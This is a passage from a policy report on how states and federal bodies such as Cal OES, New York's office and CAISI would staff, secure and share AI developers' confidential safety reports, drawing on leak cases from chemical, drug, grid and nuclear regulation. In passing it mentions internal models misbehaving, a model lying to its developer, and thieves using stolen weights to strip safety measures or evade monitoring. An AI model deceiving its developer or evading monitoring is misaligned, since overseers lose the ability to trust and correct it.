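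Cal OES's record on another technical project is discouraging. When it first requested money to replace the state's emergency telephone system in 2018, it expected to finish by 2022. It now expects to finish in 2030. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, the agency paused the work in late 2024 after emergency centres reported lost and misrouted calls during trials. The committee's staff complained that the agency's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. This is weak evidence about the AI work, because buying a telephone network is very different from reading a safety case. But both require an agency to question technical claims from companies that know more than it does.

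New York's office will have a better source of money, since the large developers will fund it, but how useful it is will depend on whom it hires. A financial regulator is used to examining companies' confidential records, but few bank examiners have worked with AI agents.

CAISI, the federal testing body, has more relevant skills than any state office. As part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it works alongside other measurement scientists. But IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at only about $15 million, part of which is a loan. The president's budget would provide $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to operate in a limited form and $84 million to do everything in the government's AI plan.

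IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for contractors or computing. CAISI could not assign all of them to company reports. According to a NIST presentation (2026), its aims in March 2026 were to support the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, follow competition with China, help people use AI securely, and protect American AI from adversaries. The last aim fits a report on stolen model weights quite well, but none of the four clearly covers a model that misbehaves inside the company that made it.

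Officials in both the executive branch and Congress see a case for giving CAISI more resources. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop (2026)). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

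State officials could also learn from CAISI's tests, for instance by comparing the results with a company's claims about a released model, but only if they can see those results. In June, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to Kratsios and the national cyber director raised the reported order to stop publishing the results. If the findings stay secret, a state without its own testing laboratory will have to rely more on what companies publish about themselves.

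The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office's work goes well beyond the safety of the most powerful models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no legal right to regular reports, but it gives an idea of what a willing government can fund. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year, more than 50 times CAISI's current funding, if it spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does.

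### How many people the work would take

If ten large developers each sent a state four internal-use reports a year, the state would receive forty, fewer than the FDA's cancer office used to get in a day. The difficulty is that someone has to read each one closely.

The table below is illustrative. Its hours are guesses, and it assumes a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on reports. The costs use IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee.

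| What the reviewer does | Hours per report | Hours a year for 40 reports | Full-time reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report once and files it | 4 | 160 | 0.1 | $35,000 |
| Compares it with earlier reports and public documents, and sends questions | 40 | 1,600 | 1 | $350,000 |
| Reviews a full safety case and its evidence, with four specialists | 400 | 16,000 | 10 | $3.5 million |

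In the full review, each of the four specialists would have two and a half weeks. One might study what the model can do, another how the company monitors it, a third the company's computer security and a fourth how it vets its staff. That is not much time for this work. IFP explains that a test score alone can be misleading, so evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see how it reached its answers. The model may have found a solution by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

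Cal OES's two proposed staff would have 80 hours for each report if they did nothing else. That is enough for the work in the middle row of the table but only a fifth of what a full review would take. In practice, they would also have to run the reporting portal and deal with incidents.

Much of a company's safety case will stay the same from quarter to quarter, so a state could fully review each developer once a year and check the other three reports only for changes. That would take 5,200 hours a year, or a little over three full-time reviewers, and cost about $1.1 million. If a full review took twice as long as the table assumes, the state would need about six reviewers. Either team would be small by the standards of the older regimes. The hard part would be recruiting six people who can do the work.

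If California, New York and Illinois each reviewed every report in full, they would need thirty people between them, all reading much the same documents.

These figures cover only reading the reports. To repeat a company's tests, reviewers would also need access to the model and enough computing power to run it. For computing, IFP adds about 8% to CAISI's staff and overhead costs, which is relatively cheap, but access is harder to get. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, even though CISA's job is to defend the infrastructure that the model might help someone attack.

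### Templates and software

The easiest way to help reviewers is to make companies report the same facts in the same form. Mezher reported that, after the FDA audit, the cancer specialist Apostolia Tsimberidou called for standard electronic forms with a fixed list of terms. On a similar form, every AI company could report what share of its model-written code goes into use without human review, with "review" defined so that a glance does not count. A reviewer could then see within minutes if one company's figure had doubled since the last quarter or was far above everyone else's.

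Forms work less well for arguments. The chemical programme had 18 clear standards, and its reviewers made mistakes by ticking them off one at a time. A company could fill in every field of the template by Delaney and colleagues and still draw the wrong conclusion from its evidence. So a regulator that adopts a template should also write guidance for its staff, with worked examples of weak safety cases.

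Reviewers could use AI models to compare reports and look for contradictions, which would save much time on a long safety case. But the best American models come from the companies that file the reports, and a regulator would not want to use a company's model to review that company's own reports or to process a competitor's secrets. A model with public weights, which the regulator could run on its own computers, would avoid both problems but be somewhat less capable.

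### Fees

Ten full-time reviewers would cost about $3.5 million a year. Split equally among ten developers, that is $350,000 each, or 0.07% of revenue for a company that earns just enough to count as a large developer. New York's approach would therefore cost the companies very little, and it could provide steadier income than yearly negotiations over a state budget.

A regulator funded by fees depends on the industry for money, but the companies have little power over it if the law sets the amount and they cannot refuse to pay. Voluntary contributions are more worrying because a company could stop contributing after an unwelcome finding. IFP supports a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and other projects at NIST, including at CAISI. The foundation might bring in talented people quickly, but it is a better way to pay for general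 training than for the salaries of the people who review contributors' reports.

### Borrowed staff

Governments can also borrow experts. CAISI offers guest-researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. IFP mentions temporary assignments from outside the federal government and staff loans from other agencies, though it thinks these alone could not support even a limited CAISI.

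Temporary staff might be more useful to a state office that needs only a handful of people. A university researcher on a two-year assignment could set up the review process and train permanent staff. Someone on loan from an AI company would probably know more about how internal models work, but should not read a competitor's report and could hardly be neutral about their employer's. They could therefore do little except teach the office's staff.

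Pay is one reason borrowing is attractive. IFP bases its estimates on a federal salary of about $195,000 and says that CAISI would have to exceed the normal federal pay limit to compete with industry for senior researchers. A state with an ordinary pay scale would presumably find it even harder to compete.

### Contracted evaluators

A state could pay an outside organisation to do the technical reading. This would be the fastest way to get a competent review, because groups such as METR already have people who have examined internal models. The chemical programme's later system is a reasonable guide to dividing the work, with contractors assessing the technical details and officials deciding what to do about them. The officials have to understand the assessment well enough to challenge it. A complaint in the 2011 memo was that a programme relied on contractors while its own staff lacked the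 necessary skills.

A state also has few evaluators to choose from, and some, including METR, depend on good relations with the companies. A contract with the state would give an evaluator another source of income. If the state has the legal power to demand documents, the contract would also make the evaluator less dependent on a company's goodwill. The contract should still bar an evaluator from reviewing a safety case that it helped write.

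### Depending on the industry for expertise

SB 53 relies on officials to check companies' claims, but Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The checks will fail if the officials know only what the companies have taught them. For example, they might accept a survey of 16 employees as a normal way to measure whether a model can replace a researcher, because they have never seen it measured another way.

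People also move between government, research and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, Chen has gone to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has left Carnegie for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a regulator benefits from hiring people who know the companies well. But a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer later may be reluctant to annoy it. Making reviewers wait a year or two before taking such a job would reduce this problem, but would also put off some of the best candidates. If two of the state's team of six left for the companies, the state would lose a third of its capacity to read their reports.

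## How do confidential reports leak?

Confidential reports leak mainly when hackers steal them, insiders talk to the press, a court or a public-records law forces their release, or staff handle them carelessly. The older regimes have had all four kinds of leak, but there is no public evidence that any of the cases below led to an attack or an injury. This is only partly reassuring, because a saboteur who used a stolen security plan would probably not reveal it.

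| Case | Route | What got out | Feared harm | Proven harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical-security portal, 2024 | Hackers | Possibly chemical holdings, security plans and data on 506,191 people | Theft or attack at plants, misuse of personal data | None known, but the agency could not rule out theft |
| European vaccine files, 2020 | Hackers | Company documents and the regulator's emails | Lost trade secrets, distrust of vaccines | Thieves published files online, some in misleading form |
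| US substation study, 2014 | Insiders and the press | The main findings | Attack on the power grid | None known |
| US grocery sales data, 2019 | Court case | Nothing, because the Supreme Court ruled against release | Shops losing business to competitors | None |
| US nuclear site list, 2009 | Carelessness | A 266-page document | Help for thieves or saboteurs | None, according to officials |

### Hackers

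On 23 January 2024 someone broke into the web portal that chemical plants had used to send reports to CISA. The programme that required the reports had lapsed six months earlier, but the portal still held what companies had filed since 2007, including lists of chemicals, plants' assessments of their own weaknesses, and their security plans. It also held personal details of staff and visitors whom the government had checked for terrorist ties.

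The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in these devices, and it says it quickly followed its own order. CISA (2024) wrote to the companies that the intruder had installed a webshell, a program that lets an attacker run commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA took the portal offline on 26 January, after warnings from a security researcher and a supplier.

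CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had copied them. But in an April 2024 notice to Congress, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later published, the Department of Homeland Security said that copies of the encryption keys were inside the portal, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them. The department also said that the "antiquated" system gave CISA too little information about what had happened to rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence". CISA had finished its investigation by June, and its letter to the companies did not mention this limitation.

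CISA sent the companies that letter on 20 June, nearly five months after it discovered the break-in. The Record, which published *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, had reported the incident in March, and the department had notified Congress on 29 March. CISA had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so it asked the companies to notify them voluntarily.

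An AI company would want to know about such a break-in within hours, so it could change its access rules and monitoring before a thief used the report. California's code, in Counsel Stack's copy, sets a deadline for companies to report incidents to Cal OES, but the same section sets no deadline for Cal OES to tell a company that its report may have leaked.

In the other theft, the hackers clearly took something. In 2020 they got into one IT application at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the European Union. According to EMA, they mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna all acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents about their vaccines, the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2021) reported.

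Some of the files appeared online in January 2021, including the agency's confidential emails about how it was evaluating the vaccines. EMA first said that the thieves had manipulated some of the correspondence. After a closer look, it said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had selected and combined messages from different people and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The agency kept to its timetable for approving COVID-19 medicines, but the damage to public trust is much harder to measure.

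A regulator has to protect its own emails as well as the companies' reports. If a reviewer emails a colleague that a company's monitoring looks weak, a thief could learn as much from that sentence as from the report, and could easily publish it out of context.

### Insiders and the press

In early 2013 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the American power grid, asked staff to identify the most critical electrical substations and simulate their failure. One senior official wrote that the result would be "a very nice road map" for someone planning an attack.

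The chairman wanted power companies to see the findings so they would protect their substations better. A senior official asked him to use generic examples instead, and he refused. He and his staff briefed companies, other agencies and congressional staff between June and October 2013. FERC had 103 signed non-disclosure agreements from industry, but not all of the federal officials and congressional staff had signed one.

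By early 2014 he was no longer chairman, and the study was in the news. Power Magazine's *OIG: Grid Threats Should Have Stayed Classified* describes a Wall Street Journal article suggesting that terrorists could black out the country by disabling nine substations. The former chairman denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing general weaknesses with at least one journalist.

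The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) called FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had labelled versions of the study inconsistently and had not always locked them away. Someone had taken a personal laptop and a portable device containing parts of the study out of the building without permission. Officials had suggested at least four times that the study might be classified, but FERC took nearly a year to ask for a formal decision, although federal rules allow 30 days.

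The study was eventually judged to be unclassified. One reason was that the predicted collapse depended on very unlikely assumptions: peak demand, the failure of every safety system and no way to restore a lost substation. Even then, the grid would have split into separate areas that still had power. Two experts who had earlier told the inspector general that the material might be classified changed their minds. The feared harm was probably exaggerated, though a list of the most important substations would still have saved an attacker some work.

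FERC produced the leaked study itself, partly from power companies' data. An AI regulator might well produce something similar by comparing every large developer's safety case and listing the weakest points. This would be very useful to the reviewers, but a leak of it would be worse than a leak of any single report.

### Public-records requests and court cases

Journalists also tried to get the substation study under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The FERC staff handling the requests did not know that some of the documents might already have a protected label. They refused the requests on other grounds, saying the study was an internal document and sensitive for law enforcement. One of FERC's lawyers pointed out that the Justice Department had not endorsed FERC's use of the law-enforcement ground, and that a specific exemption in a statute would let staff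 protect such material.

Companies often rely on the exemption for confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court made easier to use in June 2019. The case began when a newspaper publisher, Argus Leader Media, asked the government how much money individual grocery shops received through the food-stamp programme. Two lower courts sided with the publisher, and a grocers' trade association appealed.

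For decades, courts asked whether disclosure would cause a company "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court dropped this test because it had no basis in the law's text. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the new rule, under which commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the government's promise is required.

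Three of the nine justices disagreed in part. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for them that the old test went too far, but that an agency should still be able to withhold information only if releasing it would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, and not just embarrassment. Under the majority's rule, a company and an agency can keep commercial information from the public largely by agreeing to treat it as private.

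The ruling applies to federal agencies, so it would matter if an AI company sent a report to CAISI or another federal body. The company would be wise to get a written promise of confidentiality first. It would have difficulty claiming protection for any passage it had already published, and it might have to argue that a description of a model's misbehaviour counts as commercial information.

California's exemption is simpler because SB 53 lists the documents it covers, so Cal OES does not have to show that a company kept them private or that releasing them would do harm. The exemption covers incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from company staff. But it does not mention emails that officials write about those reports, or tables comparing several companies. Cal OES might be able to protect these under other exemptions, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding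 "and any document derived from them".

A public-records exemption would not necessarily protect an AI company's reports if someone sued the company and demanded them from Cal OES. The section on reports does not address whether courts can order their release or accept them as evidence, so a judge would have to apply the general rules. By contrast, CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyberattacks, keeps reports filed under it out of evidence.

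### Careless handling

On 7 May 2009 the US Government Printing Office posted on its website a 266-page draft declaration to the IAEA about the country's civilian nuclear sites. The draft gave the building and vault numbers for highly enriched uranium stored at a plant in Tennessee, and included a diagram of the storage area. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group, found the document on 1 June and posted a copy.

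Congress had exempted this information from the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption was no help, because the government published the document without anyone asking for it. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) traced the mistake through several offices:

1. The Department of Energy and the NRC marked their contributions "Official Use Only".
2. The Commerce Department combined them into a single draft. The draft carried only an IAEA marking, which had no legal meaning in the United States.
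3. The State Department sent it to the White House with a letter calling it "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that some agencies do not use.
4. White House staff passed it on without clear instructions.
5. Officials in the House of Representatives did not recognise the label, and wrongly decided that the printing office could publish the document.

The printing office produced more than 900 copies and sent about 240 to Congress and federal agencies. It recalled them, but copies were still on several websites in October. One of the document markings confused people, which is not surprising because federal agencies had more than 107 markings for sensitive unclassified documents at the time.

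Officials told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. They had removed the most dangerous information before sending the draft to Congress, and most of the rest was already public. They still thought the document was sensitive because it put so much information in one place. In a later letter to the Senate, the NRC (2010) agreed with GAO's recommendations on marking and handling.

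The NRC has also had trouble protecting Safeguards Information, its category for the security details of nuclear sites. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Protection of Safeguards Information* (2012) found records of 95 "releases" between March 2005 and October 2011. The NRC counts any failure to protect the information as a release, including leaving a document on a desk, so fewer than 95 were actual leaks. Employees reported 56 of the releases on the day they happened, but took more than 100 days to report four others.

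The larger problem was that nobody at the NRC had a complete list of releases. Employees reported them to one or more of five offices under overlapping rules, and the offices did not share the details or look for patterns. If California, New York and Illinois each investigated only their own mistakes in handling the same companies' reports, they might also lack a complete list.

### How to keep a report safe

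The NRC's system for Safeguards Information is a good starting point for AI because it protects information without classifying it. A trained employee, called a designator, decides whether a document contains protected information. Anyone who wants to read the document usually needs a background check, including a search of FBI criminal records, but not a security clearance. Whoever holds the document then decides whether that person needs it for their work. Staff keep paper copies in locked containers and electronic copies in a separate document system.

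Each step depends on someone keeping it up to date. Auditors interviewed 46 people on the NRC's list of designators, and 16 did not know they were on it. The NRC also found 137 people who had designator access to the electronic system but were not on the official list, and it could find training records for only 17 of them. A state office with a handful of reviewers could check its whole list in a few minutes each month. It should do so whenever someone changes jobs, because that person's need to know may end that day.

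Marking reports takes little effort, but the nuclear site list is a good example of how it can fail. The label should be on every page and include instructions a stranger could follow, such as "Do not copy or forward. Call this number if you find it." New York and Illinois could use the same wording as California, so that an official who received a document from another state would know what the label meant.

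Criminal penalties mainly deter officials who know they are breaking the rules. They do little to stop a foreign hacker beyond the reach of American courts, or a clerk who has never seen the label. They also may not cover everyone who has read the file. After the substation leak, the inspector general confirmed that there was apparently no penalty for someone who disclosed sensitive but unclassified information after leaving the government, or who had never worked for it. This could matter a good deal for AI, because reviewers who have read one company's reports may leave to work for its competitors.

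California's code section on these reports sets no penalty for an official who leaks one, though other state laws might apply. Cal OES could at least require every reader to sign a confidentiality agreement that still binds them after they leave. Any new penalty should exempt people who report law-breaking to the proper authority.

Classifying the reports would bring tougher penalties, but it would also make them harder to use. Officials from FERC and the energy and homeland security departments thought classification would have stopped them from discussing the substations with the companies that owned them. The inspector general disagreed, because the government has a programme that gives security clearances to company staff. States would have a further difficulty, since even FERC, a federal agency, had no authority to classify its own study.

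Separate annexes limit how much a single leak reveals, but only if the recipient also stores them separately. The chemical portal held plants' inventories, weaknesses, security plans and staff records in the same system. CISA had put extra controls between the portal's applications, which may have helped. Moving old files off the internet, or deleting those no official still needed, would have been safer still. California's section on reports does not specify how long Cal OES should keep an AI company's report. Keeping reports for a few years by default, with exceptions for open investigations, would let reviewers compare a model with its recent predecessors without creating a permanent archive of every company's weaknesses.

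A regulator could also leave the most sensitive pages with the company and send someone to read them there. The IAEA accepts this for some design information. The NRC used a similar method after an outsider who wanted to comment on a draft technical document asked in May 2011 to see the Safeguards Information behind it. An NRC employee let the person read it only at the agency's headquarters and asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The employee had to work out the procedure with colleagues because the agency had no guidance on it.

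The company might change a document between visits. To detect this, the regulator could keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a single word. A thief could not reconstruct the document from the code. Reviewers would still need to keep their own notes, which would also need protection. So it makes sense to leave only a few documents with the company, such as the layout of its security systems and the names of staff who can copy model weights.

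### AI reports as targets

A report that is more useful to its reviewers is also more dangerous if it leaks. The kind of summary California now requires may be of little use to a thief, because a company can keep it short and vague. A report that follows the template by Delaney and colleagues would be far more useful to a thief, because its annex on insiders could help them reach the model weights. Delaney and colleagues explain that a thief with the weights could remove a model's safety measures, misuse it on a large scale or use it to automate their own AI research. They also expect companies to hold back models that greatly speed up such research, which would make the internal models even more attractive to steal.

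A thief who breaks into one developer gets one company's secrets, but a thief who breaks into Cal OES could get the reports of every large developer. From January, New York and Illinois will have copies of much the same material. Suppose each of the three offices had a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. This figure is invented, but if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one break-in would be:

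*1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% in a year*

*1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% over five years*

With a single office, the five-year figure would be about 23%. Extra copies of a report mainly give thieves more places to steal it from, though they also protect it against loss.

AI has also made such attacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software originally built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, in an incident at the European Commission. The European AI Office is part of the Commission, but this does not mean that anyone reached the office's files.

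The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier when he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changed the risk calculation for all organisations.

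This suggests that a small office can do a good deal to protect itself with basic precautions, such as installing security updates quickly and not leaving sixteen years of files on an outdated system that is open to the internet. California's portal has to be online because members of the public also use it to report incidents. But Cal OES could move each company's report to an offline computer on the day it arrives, so that someone who broke into the portal would find at most a day's filings.

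SB 53's need-to-know rule applies to reports related to internal use. It does not clearly cover incident reports about models a company has already released, though such a report might describe a flaw that other attackers could use. Cal OES could apply the same rule to both kinds of report with almost no extra work.

### Fear of leaks as an excuse

Officials can also go too far in guarding against leaks of information. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution spilled at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway. The NRC identified two places where enough could have collected to start an uncontrolled nuclear reaction, which would probably have seriously injured or killed at least one worker.

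The public did not learn of the spill for more than a year. In 2004, the NRC had sealed every document about the plant and another like it, after officials found information on the NRC's website about the plant's work for the Navy that they considered protected. More than 1,740 documents disappeared from the public archive, according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*. The policy also covered the commercial part of the plant, where the spill happened.

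The secrecy kept the public from using its legal right to ask for a hearing. After the spill, the NRC changed the plant's licence and gave the public 20 days to request one. Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), citing The New York Times, notes that the NRC had stamped the order containing this offer "official use only", so nobody outside could know about it. The NRC (2007) did not release the order until July 2007, when it gave the public another 20 days. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that keeping security details from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an accident that could have killed a worker.

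The harm from secrecy is better documented here than the harm from most of the leaks. Secure the Grid's *NERC Coverup Investigation Report* makes a similar complaint about electricity. It describes how hard it was to force officials to name Pacific Gas and Electric as the utility that had exposed 30,000 records about its own computer systems on the internet. Secure the Grid is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but it is difficult to see how hiding the company's name would protect the grid once the company had secured the records.

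Critics also objected to GAO's report on the nuclear site list. In *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage*, FAS expressed surprise that GAO recommended rigorous new procedures to prevent such disclosures, although this one had done no harm. That is a reasonable objection to keeping the whole document secret, but it is less convincing for the vault numbers, because GAO published its findings only seven months after the mistake, and officials cannot always know who has downloaded a file or how they plan to use it.

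In the Tennessee case, the regulator withheld the facts from the public. An AI company might use the same fear of leaks to withhold facts from the regulator, which would be worse because nobody outside the company could then check them. A company that does not trust Cal OES with a document can ask officials to read it on the company's premises, and if it refuses that too, it is probably concerned about something other than leaks.

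Keeping reports from the public is easier to justify, but only for passages that would help someone steal a model, evade its monitoring or misuse it. Publicising that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off would have been dangerous until the company fixed them. After that, the public could safely learn that they had been off for eleven months. A regulator could ask companies to mark the sensitive passages, explain the danger in a sentence and give the date they expect it to end. It could then refuse requests to hide passages that are merely embarrassing.

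## With whom may the recipient share a report?

Whether the recipient may share a report depends on the state and the kind of report. New York's new office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with any other government body. California and Illinois let officials share incident reports, but their sharing clauses do not mention the summaries. None of the three laws requires officials to share a report, even an alarming one.

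The office that receives a warning often can't act on it. Suppose a company reports to Cal OES in its quarterly summary that an internal model can break into the control software used in many power stations. Cal OES can't repair the software. If someone told the manufacturer and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer could repair it and CISA could warn the power companies. But the summary would help a hacker too, so Cal OES has a good reason to show it to as few people as possible.

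The older regimes all let some information leave the office that first receives it, on various conditions.

| | Who else may see the information | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure reports (PCII) | Federal, state and local officials, and Congress | Officials use it to protect infrastructure or pursue crimes |
| Cyber threat data (2015 law) | Other agencies and other companies | Limits on use by regulators |
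| Drug trials (FDA) | Other federal agencies, state and foreign regulators | A written promise of secrecy, and normally no trade secrets |
| Nuclear security details (NRC) | Outsiders such as police officers and state governors | Need to know |
| Nuclear accounts (IAEA) | The agency's Board of Governors | Only as much as the agency's work requires |

### Infrastructure

Under the 2002 law behind the PCII programme, state and local officials may receive a company's protected report, but they cannot pass it on without the company's written consent. Congress and its auditors at GAO may also see it. Officials may not use these reports for unrelated regulation, but they may use them to investigate or prosecute a crime, so a company that describes its own law-breaking in a report has little protection from a prosecutor.

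The same law lets the government warn companies and the public about a threat if it conceals who supplied the information and protects the supplier's business secrets. If CISA learned of the power-station flaw this way, it could tell every owner of the software to take it offline without revealing which AI company's model found the flaw.

Companies share more technical warnings under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law lets them voluntarily give information about cyber threats to the government and to one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a law firm briefing, lists the law's protections against liability and public disclosure and its limits on how regulators may use the information. An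 AI company could probably use the law to report a flaw its model had found in someone else's software, but it would be much harder to use it to report that a model had lied to its developer.

Cyber warnings can reach many countries. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone networks. Information about it went to 80 other countries whose networks the hackers had also targeted.

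But companies have had trouble relying on the 2015 law, because Congress wrote it to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods, giving it four expiry dates in under 15 months. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and took effect again on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. Another short-term extension runs out on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

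Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the 2015 law's protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says a long renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). A state that relied on the 2015 law to pass AI warnings between companies would depend on the outcome of a dispute unrelated to AI. Putting the protection in the state's own AI law would be safer, though a state cannot control what federal courts and agencies do with a report.

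### Drugs

Federal law forbids FDA staff from revealing a company's trade secrets outside the FDA's parent department, except to a court hearing a case under the same law. The law does not let them withhold the information from Congress.

The FDA can share other confidential material, such as unpublished trial results, more freely. Its regulations let it give this material to another federal agency that agrees in writing not to disclose it further without the FDA's permission. State and foreign officials must also promise secrecy and confirm in writing that they have the legal authority to keep that promise. An official whose public-records law would force the document's release can't honestly give that confirmation.

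If volunteers in an American drug trial develop liver damage, the FDA can warn a European regulator overseeing a trial of the same drug, without revealing how the company makes the drug. An AI regulator could similarly tell a health agency that a model gives dangerous help with viruses and leave out how the company trained it, which the agency would rarely need to know.

### Nuclear material

Some outsiders may need Safeguards Information in an emergency, so the NRC's rules exempt members of Congress, state governors and police officers, among others, from the usual fingerprint check. These people must still need the information for their work. A police chief could therefore see the part of a plant's security plan that covers an armed attack without waiting weeks for a background check.

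Cal OES could prepare a similar list of people at CISA, the FBI and the health agencies who may receive an urgent AI report. Before the first emergency, it could check their identities, have them sign confidentiality agreements and test a secure way to reach them.

The IAEA is stricter about countries' accounts of their nuclear material. Under its standard agreement, it may not pass what it learns to any other country, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to staff who need it for their work and to its 35-country Board of Governors as far as the agency's duties require. It may also publish summaries if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

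The agency shares information more widely if a country breaks its agreement. Inspectors report the breach to the agency's director general, who must tell the Board. If the Board finds that the country has broken its obligations, it reports this to all member countries, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's statute sets out this order, so an inspector with alarming evidence doesn't have to work out whom to tell. The drawback is that the Board consists of governments, which can delay a finding for political reasons.

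### What SB 53 allows

SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy, allows the Attorney General or Cal OES to share incident reports and reports from company staff who raise concerns with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security.

The clause neither mentions internal-use summaries nor forbids officials to share them, so lawyers could disagree about what the omission means. The best argument against sharing them is that the next subdivision, which exempts documents from public-records requests, names all three kinds of document, including the summaries. The legislature evidently had the summaries in mind, so it presumably left them out of the sharing clause on purpose.

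The argument for sharing is that the act limits the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know" but does not say the personnel must work for Cal OES. A CISA engineer who could prevent an attack on power stations arguably has that need. I think the argument against sharing is stronger. A cautious official would probably follow it anyway, since people are more likely to blame an official for a leak than for withholding a warning nobody knew about.

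If the narrow reading is right, the law treats the same fact differently depending on who reports it. The Attorney General may send the federal government an employee's report that an internal model can hack into power stations, but Cal OES may have to withhold the same information if it comes from the company's quarterly summary. The Attorney General enforces the act but isn't clearly entitled to see the summaries either, and so might never learn that one contained a false statement.

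The rules for incident reports seem to conflict. The need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use", which should include a report on an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. But the sharing clause lets officials send incident reports to the whole legislature, and few of its 120 members would need the technical details. Officials could probably satisfy both rules by briefing the chairs of the relevant committees and giving the other members a shorter account.

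The clause also leaves out several recipients who might need a warning:

- officials in New York and Illinois, unless "state agencies" includes other states' agencies
- foreign governments
- other AI companies, and the victims of an attack

If OpenAI had filed a confidential incident report instead of announcing the Hugging Face break-in publicly, Cal OES could not have forwarded the report to Anthropic or Hugging Face under the clause. Cal OES might have been able to write its own warning with the same facts, but the act does not provide for such a warning.

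A report sent to a federal agency may also lose some of its protection. California's exemption applies to the state's public-records law, so the agency would need an exemption under the federal one. It could probably use the exemption for confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court widened in 2019. Cal OES could follow the FDA's practice and ask the agency for a written promise of secrecy before sending anything.

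Cal OES's first yearly report on incidents, due in January, may be short. Arnold and Llerena concluded that even the Hugging Face break-in arguably did not have to be reported. The yearly report also does not cover the summaries, which might describe near misses.

This is hard to reconcile with the act's stated purpose. The findings in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) call for legislation to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, which are often unreleased. A legislator who wants to know how companies use these systems may have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, even though another part of the state government has a better account.

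### New York and Illinois

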